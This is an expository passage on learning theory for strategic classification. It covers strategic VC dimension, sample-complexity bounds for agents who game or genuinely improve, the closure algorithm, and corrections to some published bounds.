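Linear rules also lose their guarantee if each agent has its own norm. The strategic VC dimension can then be infinite with only two features, even if everyone wants acceptance equally. In outline, the proof starts with n agents close together and marks 2^n points on a circle around them, one for each pattern of accepting and rejecting the agents. Each agent can reach a polygon whose corners are the points for the patterns that accept it. A straight line can separate any one point from all the others, and a rule that accepts only that point's side of the line admits exactly the agents who can reach the point. Linear rules can therefore produce all 2^n patterns for any n.

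Even with enough examples, finding a linear rule that fits the sample is NP-hard when agents' preferences are arbitrary, even if some linear rule is perfect after agents move. If everyone has the same cost function, the problem takes only polynomial time when every truly negative agent wants acceptance at least as much as every truly positive one. This includes the case where everyone wants acceptance equally.

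### When each agent has at most k moves

Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, gave a guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension. They use the gaming error and a manipulation graph in which each point can move to at most k others. If H has VC dimension d, the induced class has dimension at most about d·log(kd), and for some classes and graphs it is at least d·log k. Gaming therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by roughly log k at worst.

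The bound grows slowly because an agent's outcome depends only on the labels h gives to its starting point and to the at most k points it can reach. The outcomes of m agents therefore depend on at most (k + 1)m labels. A class of VC dimension 1 can label N points in at most N + 1 ways, as cut-offs did with 20 scores. The induced class can therefore classify m agents in all 2^m ways only if 2^m is at most (k + 1)m + 1. With 1,000 moves per agent, this condition fails at m = 14, so the induced class has VC dimension at most 13. With a million moves per agent, the limit is only 24.

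In the simplest setting that Cohen and colleagues consider, the learner knows the graph and sees each agent's original features before publishing a rule. In another, it sees those features only after the agent has responded. Both settings need the same number of examples, because the learner can publish a rule that accepts everyone during training, so that nobody moves. For a bank, this would mean granting every loan while it gathers data, and PAC learning does not account for the resulting losses. The timing of what the learner sees matters much more when agents arrive one at a time and every mistake counts.

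The learner may also not know the graph, only that it belongs to a finite family G. It then can't work out where agents would go, so it can't compute the gaming error of a rule even on its own sample. Cohen and colleagues assume that it sees each agent both before and after the move, and that agents choose at random among the accepted points they can reach. Their method for the realizable case is:

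1. For each agent in the sample, publish a rule that rejects only the agent's current features and accepts everything else. The agent's response reveals one of its possible moves.
2. Find the pairs of a graph in G and a rule in H that are consistent with every observed move and give every sampled agent the correct outcome.
3. Of these pairs, choose one whose graph has the fewest moves from the sampled points, and publish its rule.

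The last step is necessary because observed moves can rule out a graph with too few moves but not one with too many. For example, a graph in which everyone can move anywhere is consistent with any data.

Ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, this method needs about

(d·log k + k·log|G|) / ε

examples, where |G| is the number of candidate graphs. The factor k appears because an agent with k possible moves reveals any particular one only once in k tries on average. Some dependence on log|G| is unavoidable, even with one move per point and a class of VC dimension 1. If no pair of graph and rule is perfect, the guarantee weakens, and the error may be about k times that of the best pair.

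### An easy class that gaming makes unlearnable

The log k bound gives no guarantee when agents can reach infinitely many points, as they can on a continuous score. Filmus and colleagues proved that learning can then fail even with simple moves on a line, whereas most of the earlier examples of failure relied on irregular graphs, costs that differed between agents or an unusual loss. In their setting, error is measured by the gaming error, the learner knows the moves, and every agent can move up to the same distance r. They constructed a class of rules on the line that has VC dimension 1 but whose induced class has infinite VC dimension for every r above zero.

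A small version has three agents, a reach of 1/3, and one rule for each subset S of {1, 2, 3}. Each rule has a decimal code whose nth digit after the point is 1 if S contains n and 0 otherwise. The rule accepts only the points formed by adding its code to a member of S. For S = {1, 3}, the code is 0.101, so the rule accepts only 1.101 and 3.101.

| Subset S | Code | Points the rule accepts |
|---|---|---|
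| None | 0 | None |
| {1} | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| {2} | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| {3} | 0.001 | 3.001 |
| {1, 2} | 0.11 | 1.11, 2.11 |
| {1, 3} | 0.101 | 1.101, 3.101 |
| {2, 3} | 0.011 | 2.011, 3.011 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.111 | 1.111, 2.111, 3.111 |

No point appears twice in the last column, so if nobody moves, a single positive example identifies the rule. The class also can't label two points in every possible way. That would require one rule containing both points and another containing only the first, so the first point would appear twice. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

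Suppose three agents start at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓. The first can reach any point from 1 to 1⅔, the second any point from 2 to 2⅔, and the third any point from 3 to 3⅔. Under the rule for {1, 3}, the first agent moves to 1.101 and the third to 3.101, while the second has no accepted point within reach. Each of the other rules also admits exactly the agents in its subset. Together the eight rules admit all eight possible subsets of the three agents, so the induced class has dimension 3.

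The same construction works for any number of agents and any reach r. To obtain a single class that fails for every r, Filmus and colleagues placed infinitely many such blocks along the line, covering every number of agents at every scale. For any r, the blocks at the matching scale contain arbitrarily large groups of agents that the rules can sort in every possible way.

This doesn't contradict the log k bound, because each agent on a continuous line has infinitely many moves. In the small example, each agent can reach only four points that at least one rule accepts. With n agents, each can reach 2^(n−1) such points, so the dimension grows with the logarithm of the number of useful moves, which is consistent with Cohen and colleagues' bound.

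In practice, scores have a limited number of decimal places, which makes k finite again. With three decimals and a reach of 1/3, an agent can reach 667 scores, including its own. By the counting argument above, a class of VC dimension 1 has an induced class of dimension at most 13. With six decimals, the bound is 23. The infinite dimension therefore depends on unlimited precision, but finer measurement raises the number of examples that may be needed.

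### Rules and moves that a formula can describe

Filmus and colleagues also found a condition that rules out such failures on continuous features. The induced class is learnable if one formula, with a fixed number p of adjustable parameters, describes all the rules in H and another formula describes which points each agent can reach. A linear rule on l features, for example, has l + 1 parameters, its weights and its cut-off. The formulas may use arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, along with "and", "or", "not", "there is" and "for all".

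The proof starts by writing the induced rule as a formula of the same kind, with no added parameters: there is a point x′ that x can reach and that h accepts. Any set of real numbers defined by such a formula consists of finitely many points and intervals. A theorem by Johnson and Laskowski then implies that the induced class can classify m agents in at most C·m^p ways, for some constant C. Since 2^m eventually exceeds this number, the VC dimension is finite.

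In the realizable case, any empirical risk minimiser on the induced class needs at most on the order of

(p·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) + K) / ε

examples, where K depends on the rules and the moves but not on ε. When ε is very small, the first term dominates, and the number of parameters matters more than the details of how agents move. At ordinary error rates K can matter a great deal, and what is known about it depends on the formulas. In the table, D grows with the number and degree of the polynomials, and F with the number of variables. In the second row, both also count the exponentials.

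| What the formulas use | K | VC dimension of the induced class |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial equations and inequalities only | Order p²·l·log D | Order p²·l·log D |
| Exponentials as well, and "there is" but not "for all" | A computable function of F, times log D | Order log D for fixed F |
| Exponentials, "there is" and "for all" | Finite, with no explicit bound | Finite, with no explicit bound |

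These results cover decision trees of fixed depth with polynomial tests, neural networks of fixed size with the usual activation functions, and moves limited by most common distances. Agents may differ in how far they can move, provided a formula describes the difference. One of Filmus and colleagues' examples has linear rules on two features, where the second feature measures an agent's resources and determines how far the agent can move. The guarantee doesn't apply to Sundaram and colleagues' infinite example because it uses a separately designed polygon for each agent, and no single formula of this kind can describe such polygons for arbitrarily many agents.

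This generality makes the bound loose. For linear rules on 10 features, p²·l is 1,210 before the logarithm and the constant are included, whereas Sundaram and colleagues' exact dimension for a shared norm is 11.

The condition excludes patterns that repeat forever, such as a movement set defined by a sine wave over the whole line. This exclusion is necessary because the failure returns if formulas can pick out the whole numbers. Filmus and colleagues show this with a class that has one whole-number parameter a. For every whole number y except 0, the rule accepts y plus the fractional part of √2·a·y. The class has VC dimension 1, but its induced class has infinite dimension for any reach between 0 and 1/2. There are arbitrarily large groups of agents in which, for any subset, some value of a puts accepted points within reach of exactly the agents in that subset. So a class defined by a very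 short formula, without an elaborate code, can have an unlearnable induced class.

Some movement sets defined by integrals also fall outside the condition. This matters when an agent's features are themselves a probability distribution. For example, an agent might be able to shift its distribution by a limited total variation distance, which is half the area between the old and new density curves. For normal distributions this distance has no formula of the permitted kind, but Filmus and colleagues extended their explicit bounds to this case when the parameters stay within a bounded range.

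## How real improvement can bring the error to exactly zero

In the hiring test, any published cut-off from 0.60 to 0.65 gives zero error if candidates really improve. Attias and colleagues proved that a learner can reliably find such a cut-off from a finite number of examples, and can also reach zero error for rectangles, linear rules and graphs. They write that nobody had previously observed this for non-trivial problems, with or without strategic agents.

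These results are for realizable problems, and the error is the improvement error under the worst-case convention.

### Publishing the lowest passing score

For cut-offs, the learner publishes the lowest score among the positive examples in its sample. If the weakest past candidate who could do the job scored 0.63, the cut-off is 0.63. If the sample contains no positive examples, the learner publishes 1, the top of the scale.

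Let t* be the true cut-off, t the published one and r the distance that everyone can move. The proof that this works has four steps:

1. Every positive example scores at least t*, so t is at least t*. Anyone who reaches t is therefore qualified.
2. Agents who start between t − r and t can reach t. They move, and the rule correctly accepts them.
3. Agents who start below t − r can't reach t, so they stay and the rule rejects them. This is a mistake only for those at t* or above. The error is therefore the share of agents between t* and t − r, and it is zero if t is at most t* + r.
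4. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, t exceeds t* + ε only when none of the m examples falls between t* and t* + ε. The probability of this is at most (1−ε)^m.

With (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples, then, t is at most t* + ε with probability at least 1−δ, and the error is at most

(ε − r)₊,

which means ε − r, or zero if that is negative. Without movement, the same sample guarantees only an error of at most ε.

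Setting ε equal to the reach r gives zero error. With r = 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, 0.95^m must be at most 0.05, so the learner needs at least m = 59 examples. The table gives the number of examples for other reaches.

| Reach | Examples for zero error at 95% confidence | Error the same sample guarantees if nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 149 | 0.02 |
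| 0.01 | 299 | 0.01 |

The guarantee still has a 5 per cent chance of failing, but when it fails the error is usually small. With 59 examples and a reach of 0.05, the error exceeds 2 per cent in about 1.4 per cent of samples and 5 per cent in about 0.2 per cent of them.

The learner can choose its cut-off without knowing the reach, but it needs the reach to tell when it has enough examples. If it assumes a reach of 0.05 and the real one is 0.03, 59 examples still give zero error with probability 83 per cent. A wrong estimate of the reach matters more when correcting for gaming, because the learner has to raise the cut-off by exactly the distance that agents can move.

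The learner's choice of the lowest passing score matters, even though any cut-off between the highest failing score and the lowest passing score fits the sample equally well. The midpoint, a natural choice in the standard setting, falls below the true cut-off about half the time, and the improvement error then jumps to more than 5 per cent, as it did at 0.599.

The lowest passing score also gives little protection if candidates are gaming. With 59 examples, its gaming error in the hiring test averages about 3.5 per cent. More data eventually increases this error, because the published cut-off approaches 0.60, where the error is 5 per cent.

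### Why the usual lower bound no longer applies

In the two-point argument for the standard model, two rules agree on point a and disagree on point b, so a learner that hasn't seen b must guess its label. Now suppose a is truly positive and agents at b can move to a. The learner can accept a and reject b. Agents at b then move to a and become truly positive, so the learner classifies them correctly whatever the true label of b was. A single example at a is therefore enough for zero error.

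The old argument still works if a is truly negative or if agents at b can't reach it. Zero error therefore depends on where the agents are as well as how far they can move. For cut-offs, the learner needs at least one example that scores between t* and t* + r. If a share q of agents score in that range, this takes about (1/q)·ln(1/δ) examples. If only 1 per cent of candidates scored between 0.60 and 0.65, the learner would need 299 examples instead of 59. Because q can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of examples guarantees zero error for every distribution, although the ordinary PAC guarantee of an error of at most ε does hold for every distribution.

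### The closure algorithm

Using the lowest passing score as the cutoff is a special case of an older method called the closure algorithm, which ignores the negative examples and publishes the smallest rule in the class that accepts every positive example.

A smallest rule always exists if the class is intersection-closed. This means that the region where any two rules in the class both accept is itself the accepted region of a rule in the class. Two cut-offs both accept exactly the scores above the higher one, so cut-offs have this property. So do rectangles with sides parallel to the axes, because two overlapping rectangles overlap in a rectangle. The smallest rule is then the overlap of all the rules in the class that accept every positive example. (Some classes, such as unions of two intervals, lack this property, and real improvement can make them impossible to learn.)

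The closure algorithm never leads anyone to move to a false positive. The true rule f* belongs to the class and accepts every positive example, so it is one of the rules the algorithm intersects. The published rule therefore accepts only points that f* also accepts, all of which are truly positive.

Two of the three kinds of improvement error that Sharma and Sun list require the classifier to accept a truly negative point, so neither can occur here. The published rule can misclassify only agents who are truly positive, rejected and unable to reach an accepted point. These agents don't move, so they would also be errors in the standard model. The closure algorithm's improvement error is therefore never larger than its error in the standard model, for any distribution and any set of possible moves.

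Attias and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee for every intersection-closed class of finite VC dimension d. Earlier work showed that the closure algorithm reaches the optimal standard rate for such classes, so on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples also suffice for an improvement error of at most ε. The worst-case assumption about where agents end up does not weaken the guarantee, because every accepted point is truly positive. However, the argument requires the problem to be realizable. If the true rule is outside the class, the smallest rule that contains the positive examples may also contain truly negative points.

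A rule that accepts only where the data leave no doubt is called conservative, or risk-averse. The closure algorithm's rule is conservative because it accepts only points that every rule in the class that fits the sample also accepts. Attias and colleagues conclude that real improvement favours conservative rules in general, since it makes false acceptances more harmful and false rejections less so. In their experiments, they approximate this caution by penalising false acceptances more heavily in training.

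### Rectangles and a mistake in the printed bound

Suppose a job requires two measured features, each within a certain range, so the true rule is a rectangle. Each agent can change both features by up to r at the same time. The closure algorithm publishes the smallest rectangle that contains the positive examples, and agents in a strip of width r around it can move inside.

Attias and colleagues state that, with on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples for d features, the improvement error is at most ε minus the probability of the whole strip, or zero if that is negative. For a uniform distribution on the unit square and a learned rectangle with sides l₁ and l₂, they give the probability of the strip as

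2r(l₁ + l₂) + 4r².

This subtracts too much. The standard error includes only truly positive agents whom the learned rectangle leaves out, but the strip also contains truly negative agents. They may well improve by moving in, but their moves can't reduce the error because the rule already correctly rejected them where they started.

For example, suppose the true rectangle runs from 0.2 to 0.8 in both features, and r is 0.05. The learner has found the right range for the second feature but accepts only 0.3 to 0.8 for the first.

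| Agents outside the learned rectangle | Share of all agents |
|---|---|
| Truly positive | 0.06 |
| Truly positive and able to move in | 0.03 |
| Truly positive and unable to move in | 0.03 |
| Truly negative and able to move in | 0.09 |
| Whole strip of agents able to move in | 0.12 |

The standard error is 0.06. Subtracting the whole strip would give 0.06 − 0.12, which is negative, so the printed bound is zero when ε is 0.06. But agents whose first feature is between 0.20 and 0.25 are qualified and can't reach 0.30. They make up 3 per cent of the population, so movement only halves the error, to 0.03.

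The corresponding bound for cut-offs also subtracts everyone who can move, but this is harmless when scores have a continuous distribution. The band below a published cut-off includes truly negative agents only if it covers all the qualified agents whom the cut-off leaves out, and then the error is zero. A strip around a rectangle, by contrast, also runs along the sides that the learner got right, where there are no errors to remove.

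A larger constant in the number of examples wouldn't make the printed bound correct. If the true rectangle is long and thin enough, the sample will contain only a few positive examples, scattered along its length. They will usually leave a gap of more than r at one end or the other, so some qualified agents remain out of reach. The printed bound is still zero, because the truly negative agents along the two long sides make the strip large enough.

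Naggita, who co-wrote the original paper, restates the bound unchanged in the 2026 thesis. Subtracting only the part of the strip that lies inside the true rectangle corrects the bound. The improvement error is then the share of agents who are inside the true rectangle but more than r outside the learned one in at least one feature.

Zero error is still possible for rectangles. The error is zero if each side of the learned rectangle is within r of the corresponding true side. In the example, this happens if the sample includes at least one agent from each of four bands, 0.05 wide and 0.6 long, just inside the sides of the true rectangle. Each band holds 3 per cent of agents, so the chance that a sample of m agents misses at least one band is at most 4·0.97^m, which falls below 5 per cent at m = 144. If nobody moved, one example in each band would guarantee only that the error is at most 11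 per cent.

With d features there are 2d bands, and the one with the fewest agents largely determines how many examples the learner needs. A long, thin true rectangle takes many examples to learn because the bands at its two ends contain very few agents.

### Linear rules on a sphere

The next result concerns linear rules with a cut-off of zero. Such a rule accepts an agent if the angle between the agent's feature vector and the rule's weight vector is at most 90 degrees, so it accepts half of all directions (a half-space). Attias and colleagues assume that agents are spread uniformly over the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, with d greater than 2, and that each agent can rotate its feature vector by an angle of up to r.

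Half-spaces are not intersection-closed, because two of them can overlap in a wedge. There is therefore no smallest half-space containing the positive examples. Instead, the learner accepts a point only if every half-space that fits the sample accepts it. The true rule fits the sample, so everything the learner accepts is truly positive, as with the closure algorithm. The published rule is usually not a half-space, so the learner is improper.

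The learner also has to make sure that every qualified agent can reach an accepted point. The proof measures angles in radians and uses the fact that two half-spaces whose weight vectors are an angle θ apart disagree about a share θ/π of agents:

1. A half-space whose weight vector is more than r away from the true one has a standard error above r/π. By the usual VC bounds, a large enough sample will very likely rule out all such half-spaces.
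2. Every half-space that still fits the sample then has a weight vector within r of the true one.
3. A truly positive agent is at most 90 degrees from the true weight vector. By turning towards it by r, the agent gets to within 90 degrees minus r.
4. The agent is now at most 90 degrees from the weight vector of every half-space that fits the sample. All of them accept it, so the learner does too.

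Ignoring logarithmic factors, zero error needs on the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / r

examples. This is the standard rate with the reach in place of the permitted error. If agents can turn by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the learner needs only as much data as it takes to rule out half-spaces with a standard error above 3.2 per cent.

The learner's rule can be complicated, since it may depend on many half-spaces. Attias and colleagues point out that a single linear rule can achieve the same result if the learner knows r. The learner collects enough data to find a weight vector within r/2 of the true one, then accepts only agents within 90 degrees minus r/2 of the learned vector. For feature and weight vectors of length 1, this means raising the cut-off from zero to sin(r/2), or about 0.05 when r is 0.1 radians. All accepted points are then within 90 degrees of the true weight vector, so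 they are truly positive. Every qualified agent starts within 90 degrees plus r/2 of the learned vector, so turning by r is enough to be accepted.

This resembles the raised cut-off that cancels the effect of gaming. Here, though, the learner raises the cut-off by half the agents' reach to allow for its uncertainty about the weights, and relies on the agents to move far enough to meet the higher cut-off.

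The proof depends on agents being spread evenly in all directions (Attias and colleagues note that any spherically symmetric distribution is enough). If hardly any agents were near the true boundary, a half-space could fit a large sample while pointing in quite a different direction from the true one. Some of the few qualified agents near the boundary might then be too far from any point the learner accepts.

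### Agents on a graph

Zero error is also possible without any geometry. Let the agents occupy the n nodes of a manipulation graph in which every edge runs both ways. Every labelling of the nodes is possible, so the learner can't infer one node's label from the others. On each draw, the learner sees the label of a node chosen uniformly at random. It then accepts exactly the nodes it has seen to be positive.

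This learner makes no mistakes on truly negative agents. Those next to an accepted node move there and become truly positive, and the learner correctly rejects the rest, which stay where they are. It also classifies a truly positive agent correctly if the sample contains the agent's own node or a truly positive neighbour. The error is therefore zero once the sample covers every truly positive node in this way, and it remains to work out how many draws that takes.

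Suppose each positive node has at least k positive neighbours. A single draw covers a given positive node with probability at least (k + 1)/n, so m draws all miss it with probability at most e^(−m(k+1)/n). There are at most n positive nodes, so the chance that any of them remains uncovered is at most n times this. It drops to δ once m reaches

n·(ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (k + 1).

With 1,000 nodes, at least 49 positive neighbours for each positive node and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 200 labels. Some draws repeat, so 200 draws reveal the labels of about 180 different nodes on average. If nobody could move, the learner would have to guess the other 820 or so labels, and would get about half of them wrong if they were random. Seeing every node at least once with the same confidence would take about 9,900 draws by the same formula.

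The bound depends on the worst-connected positive node. If even one positive node has no positive neighbours, the learner has to draw that node itself, which takes about 3,000 draws for 95 per cent confidence. Agents who can take several steps along the edges can reach more nodes. The same results apply to them, using a graph that directly joins every pair of nodes within that number of steps of each other.

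Attias and colleagues also show that on some graphs no learner can do much better. Their example divides the nodes into groups of k + 1, with an edge between every two nodes in the same group and none between groups, so agents can't move to another group. If the sample contains no nodes from a group, that group's nodes might all be truly negative or all truly positive. The learner errs in the first case if it accepts any of them, and in the second if it accepts none.

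The learner must therefore see at least one node from each group. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which someone draws coupons at random until they have every kind. With n/(k + 1) groups, the number of draws is on the order of

(n/(k + 1)) · log(n/(k + 1)),

which matches the upper bound except for the logarithmic factor. In the example there would be 20 groups of 50 nodes, and it takes 72 draws on average to see all of them.

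### Choosing the examples to show

A teacher who knows all the labels can use fewer examples than a random sample needs. Attias and colleagues consider a teacher who chooses which labelled nodes to show to a risk-averse student, who accepts only the nodes they have seen labelled positive.

The teacher can show a dominating set of the positive nodes, meaning a set of them such that every other positive node is next to at least one node in the set. Every truly positive agent then starts at an accepted node or can move to one, so the student has zero error. If the set left some positive node uncovered, this student would make an error, because an agent there would be qualified but rejected and unable to move to an accepted node. The minimum number of examples the teacher needs is therefore the size of the smallest dominating set.

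If all 20 groups in the earlier example are positive, the teacher needs to show only 20 nodes, one from each group. A random sample needs 117 draws to include every group with 95 per cent confidence.

For any other graph with 1,000 nodes and at least 49 positive neighbours for each positive node, 95 examples are enough. If the teacher picks each positive node independently with probability 0.08, it picks at most 80 nodes on average. A positive node is uncovered only if the teacher picks neither it nor any of its neighbours, which has probability at most 0.92^50, or about 1.5 per cent. Adding all the uncovered nodes to the picked ones gives a set with fewer than 96 nodes on average, so at least one such set has 95 nodes or fewer.

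## Which classes of rules can be learned when improvement is real

In the standard model, a class of rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Attias and colleagues proved that when agents really improve, some classes with infinite VC dimension become learnable and some with finite VC dimension stop being learnable.

### Learning with an infinite VC dimension

Suppose every agent can move anywhere and the class has infinite VC dimension. The learner draws (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples. If one of them is positive, the learner publishes a rule that accepts only that point. Everyone else moves there and becomes truly positive, so the error is zero. If all the examples are negative, the learner rejects everyone. This misclassifies only the truly positive agents, and if they made up more than ε of the population, the sample would have included one with probability at least 1−δ. For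 an error of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, 299 examples are enough for any class.

Agents don't have to be this mobile. *Online Learning with Improving Agents* (Ashkezari and Ben-David, 2026) gives an example with infinitely many pairs of points. An agent at the first point of a pair can move only to the second, which every rule in the class accepts. The rules can label the first points in any way. A learner that accepts only the second points makes no mistakes and needs no examples.

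### One hidden point

For the other direction, Attias and colleagues use unions of two intervals, a class of VC dimension 4. Scores are uniform between 0 and 1. Agents between 1/4 and 3/4 can't move, and all others can move anywhere. The true rule accepts every score from 1/4 to 3/4 except a single point b, chosen at random in that range. No example will fall on b, so the learner can't use the sample to locate it.

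The proof considers how much the learner's published rule accepts:

- **At most 1/4 of the scale.** Truly positive agents make up half the population and can't move, so the rule wrongly rejects at least a quarter of all agents.
- **More than 1/4 of the scale.** If the rule accepts a point outside the middle range, that point is truly negative. If it doesn't, it accepts more than half of the middle range, and so accepts b with probability above 1/2. Once the rule accepts a truly negative point, the agents outside the middle can all move there. The worst-case convention then counts them as errors, and they are half the population.

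The expected error is therefore at least 1/4, however large the sample. Adding the two kinds of error gives a stronger result. If the rule accepts a share p of the middle range and nothing outside it, it wrongly rejects (1 − p)/2 of all agents. With probability p it also accepts b and misclassifies another half of the population. The expected total is (1 − p)/2 + p/2 = 1/2 for every p. A learner with unlimited data does no better than one that ignores the data and rejects everyone, even though the true rule would have zero error.

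The VC dimension doesn't prevent this because it controls the standard error, which weights a wrongly accepted point by the share of agents who start there. The improvement error also depends on how many agents can reach the point, and half the population can reach b even though nobody starts there.

### Ties and gaps of zero width

This example has two artificial features, the worst-case choice among accepted points and a gap with no width. The first matters a great deal, because if agents instead move to the nearest accepted point, the learner can publish the interval from its lowest positive example to its highest. Agents from outside stop at the ends of this interval, which are truly positive, and the only errors are the few qualified agents just beyond the ends. With enough data, the error becomes arbitrarily small.

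The gap's zero width matters less, because even if the gap is 0.0001 wide, a sample of 1,000 examples will have no point in it about 90 per cent of the time. A larger sample would have one, but the class also contains rules with narrower gaps, so no fixed number of examples is enough for all of them.

A proper learner, which has to publish a rule from the class, can fail even without these features. Suppose applicants can take course U or course V, and only one qualifies them for a job. The class contains two rules, "accept those who took U" and "accept those who took V". If all past applicants were unqualified and took neither course, the learner has to guess which rule to publish. If it guesses wrong, every applicant takes the wrong course. There are no ties, because each applicant can reach only one accepted point. If a few past applicants took a course, the learner needs a sample large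 enough to include one of them, and the required size grows without limit as such applicants become rarer. An improper learner could avoid all errors by rejecting everyone, but nobody would improve.

Shrivastava and colleagues proved that a learner can get close to the best linear rule, even if no linear rule is perfect, when ties are broken in a fixed way rather than in the worst case. But their learner can look up the probability of being qualified at any point, including points where no agent starts, so it could also check whether course U works before publishing a rule.

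### Comparison with gaming

Learning can be much easier when agents really improve than when they game the classifier. In another example from Attias and colleagues, half the agents are truly positive and everyone can move anywhere. Five examples include at least one positive point with probability 97 per cent, and a rule that accepts only one such point has zero improvement error, because everyone moves there and becomes truly positive. If agents are gaming, a rule that accepts at least one point ends up accepting everyone, including the unqualified half. A rule that accepts no points rejects the qualified half, so the gaming error is at least 1/2 in both cases.

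Sharma and Sun conclude from such examples that if a true rule may put more than a fraction ε of the agents on each side, no learner can guarantee a gaming error of at most ε for every possible movement set. When improvement is real, many classes do have such a guarantee.

Conversely, a finite strategic VC dimension is enough for learning under gaming but not under improvement, as the hidden-point example shows. An agent outside the middle range can reach every point, so a rule can reject it only by accepting nobody. If the class can label a group of two or more agents in every possible way, they must therefore all be in the middle range. Those agents can't move, and two intervals can label at most four of them in every possible way. The strategic VC dimension is 4, yet the class is unlearnable when improvement is real.

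Attias and colleagues prove the same theorem with a different example, which doesn't work as printed. Agents below 3/4 can move by up to 1/4, the rest can't move, and the true rule accepts everything from 1/2 upwards except a hidden point above 3/4. The stated lower bound of 1/16 on the expected error is wrong, because a learner that accepts everyone from 1/2 upwards has zero error. The agents it accepts stay where they are, and the agents it rejects can't reach 3/4. Naggita repeats the example unchanged. The example works if the region the true rule accepts starts at 3/4 instead, and the expected error is then at least 1/8.

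The theorem shows less than it seems to, because the learner's error in the hidden-point example is 1/2 under both gaming and improvement. The class counts as learnable under gaming because 1/2 is the lowest possible error there, and rejecting everyone achieves it. The same error counts as failure under improvement because a perfect rule exists.

The improvement error can be higher than the gaming error in absolute terms only if some qualified agents become unqualified by moving. If every point that agents can move to is truly positive, this can't happen, and no published rule has a higher improvement error than gaming error. It does happen to the athlete who trains for a strength test and loses the endurance the selectors want. Accepting the athlete is then a mistake under improvement but correct under gaming, where moving leaves their endurance unchanged.

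Extending the hidden-point example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the agents in the middle range are athletes with endurance, and add a strength test that they can all pass by giving up their endurance and that nobody else can pass. Under gaming, a rule that accepts only those who pass the test makes no mistakes, since it admits all the athletes and nobody else. Under improvement, the same rule is wrong about every athlete it admits, because they have really lost their endurance. Any rule that relies on the original scores still faces the hidden point, so every learner has an expected improvement error of at least 1/2.

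### True rules outside the class

The results so far assume that the true rule belongs to the class. If it doesn't, improvement can make a harmless approximation useless. Attias and colleagues show this with an example where scores lie between −1 and 1 and agents can move to any rational number. The truly positive agents are those with irrational scores above 0. The learner may publish only unions of a limited number of open intervals.

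If nobody moves, accepting everything between 0 and 1 has zero error, because the rational scores, which are all truly negative, have probability zero. But every open interval contains rational scores. If the learner accepts any interval, the agents below 0 all move to rational scores inside it, which gives an error of at least 1/2. If it accepts nothing, it rejects the half of the population that is truly positive. The best error in the class therefore rises from 0 to 1/2 when agents can improve.

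The result depends on the limit on which rules the learner may publish. Ties do not affect it, since every available destination is truly negative. Naggita restates the result in these terms, with a true rule that belongs to a larger class than the one the learner can choose from. The true rule would have zero error if the learner could publish it.

### Which classes proper learners can learn

A learner may not know how agents can move, so it helps to know which classes are learnable for every movement set. Intersection-closed classes of finite VC dimension d are learnable in this sense, and the closure algorithm learns them from on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples. Unions of two intervals are not intersection-closed, because two such unions can overlap in three separate intervals.

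Attias and colleagues also proved a partial converse for finite sets of points. Suppose every rule in the class rejects the same point, and the class is not intersection-closed on the remaining points. Then, for some distribution and movement set, no proper learner succeeds. The two courses are an example, with "no course" as the point that both rules reject.

Sharma and Sun found the exact condition by starting from an older problem, learning with one-sided error, in which nobody moves and the learner must have a low error rate without accepting any truly negative point. A proper learner can do this exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and is minimally consistent. A class is minimally consistent if, whenever some rule in it fits a non-empty sample, there is a least such rule, whose accepted region lies inside that of every other rule that fits.

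A class is nearly minimally consistent if this holds for every sample with at least one negative example, so samples with only positive examples don't need a least rule. Sharma and Sun proved that a class is properly learnable with improvements for every movement set and distribution if and only if it has finite VC dimension and is nearly minimally consistent.

All the classes in the table have finite VC dimension, so the last column shows which of them a proper learner can always learn.

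| Class | Intersection-closed | Minimally consistent | Nearly minimally consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs or rectangles, plus the rule that rejects everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two points, each rule accepts exactly one | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three points, each rule rejects exactly one | No | No | Yes |
| The two courses, with "no course" as a third point | No | No | No |
| Unions of two intervals | No | No | No |

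The second and fourth rows differ only by one point that both rules reject. With two points, any single example identifies the true rule. An example at the third point fits both rules, and agents who start there can move to whichever point the learner wrongly accepts.

Both parts of the condition are necessary. The VC dimension must be finite because the problem reduces to the standard model when nobody can move. The class must also be nearly minimally consistent. If it isn't, some sample with a negative example x₋ has no least rule. Suppose the agents are spread evenly over the points of this sample, and only those at x₋ can move, to anywhere they like. If the learner publishes a rule that doesn't fit the sample, it is wrong about at least one of these points. If the published rule does fit, it isn't the least one, so some other rule that fits rejects a point that the published rule accepts.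 This other rule could be the true one, since it also fits the data. If it is, agents at x₋ can move to that point, and the learner is wrong about all of them.

To show that the condition is sufficient, Sharma and Sun give a learner with two cases:

1. If the sample contains a negative example, publish the least rule that fits. As with the closure algorithm, this rule accepts only truly positive points, so its improvement error can't exceed its standard error.
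2. If all the examples are positive, publish any rule that fits. With enough data, a sample like this is likely only if almost everyone is truly positive. A rule with low standard error then accepts almost everyone, and the agents it accepts don't move, so few agents are left who could move to a wrongly accepted point.

Sharma and Sun give a sample size on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε. But the second case allows any rule that fits, and for some classes that requires an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the d term.

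The class with three points shows why the second case needs separate treatment. Each rule accepts two of the points 1, 2 and 3 and rejects the other. Suppose the sample contains only positive examples at point 1. The true rule then rejects either 2 or 3, and neither of these rules lies inside the other, so there is no least rule. If the learner publishes the rule that rejects 2 but the true rule rejects 3, the published rule wrongly accepts agents at 3, and agents at 2 may move to 3 and lose their qualification.

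All these errors involve agents who start at 2 or 3, and a single example at either point would have identified the true rule. If the two points together hold more than 5 per cent of agents, a sample of 59 examples misses both with probability below 5 per cent. So with 95 per cent confidence, the learner's error is at most 5 per cent, whatever the movement set.

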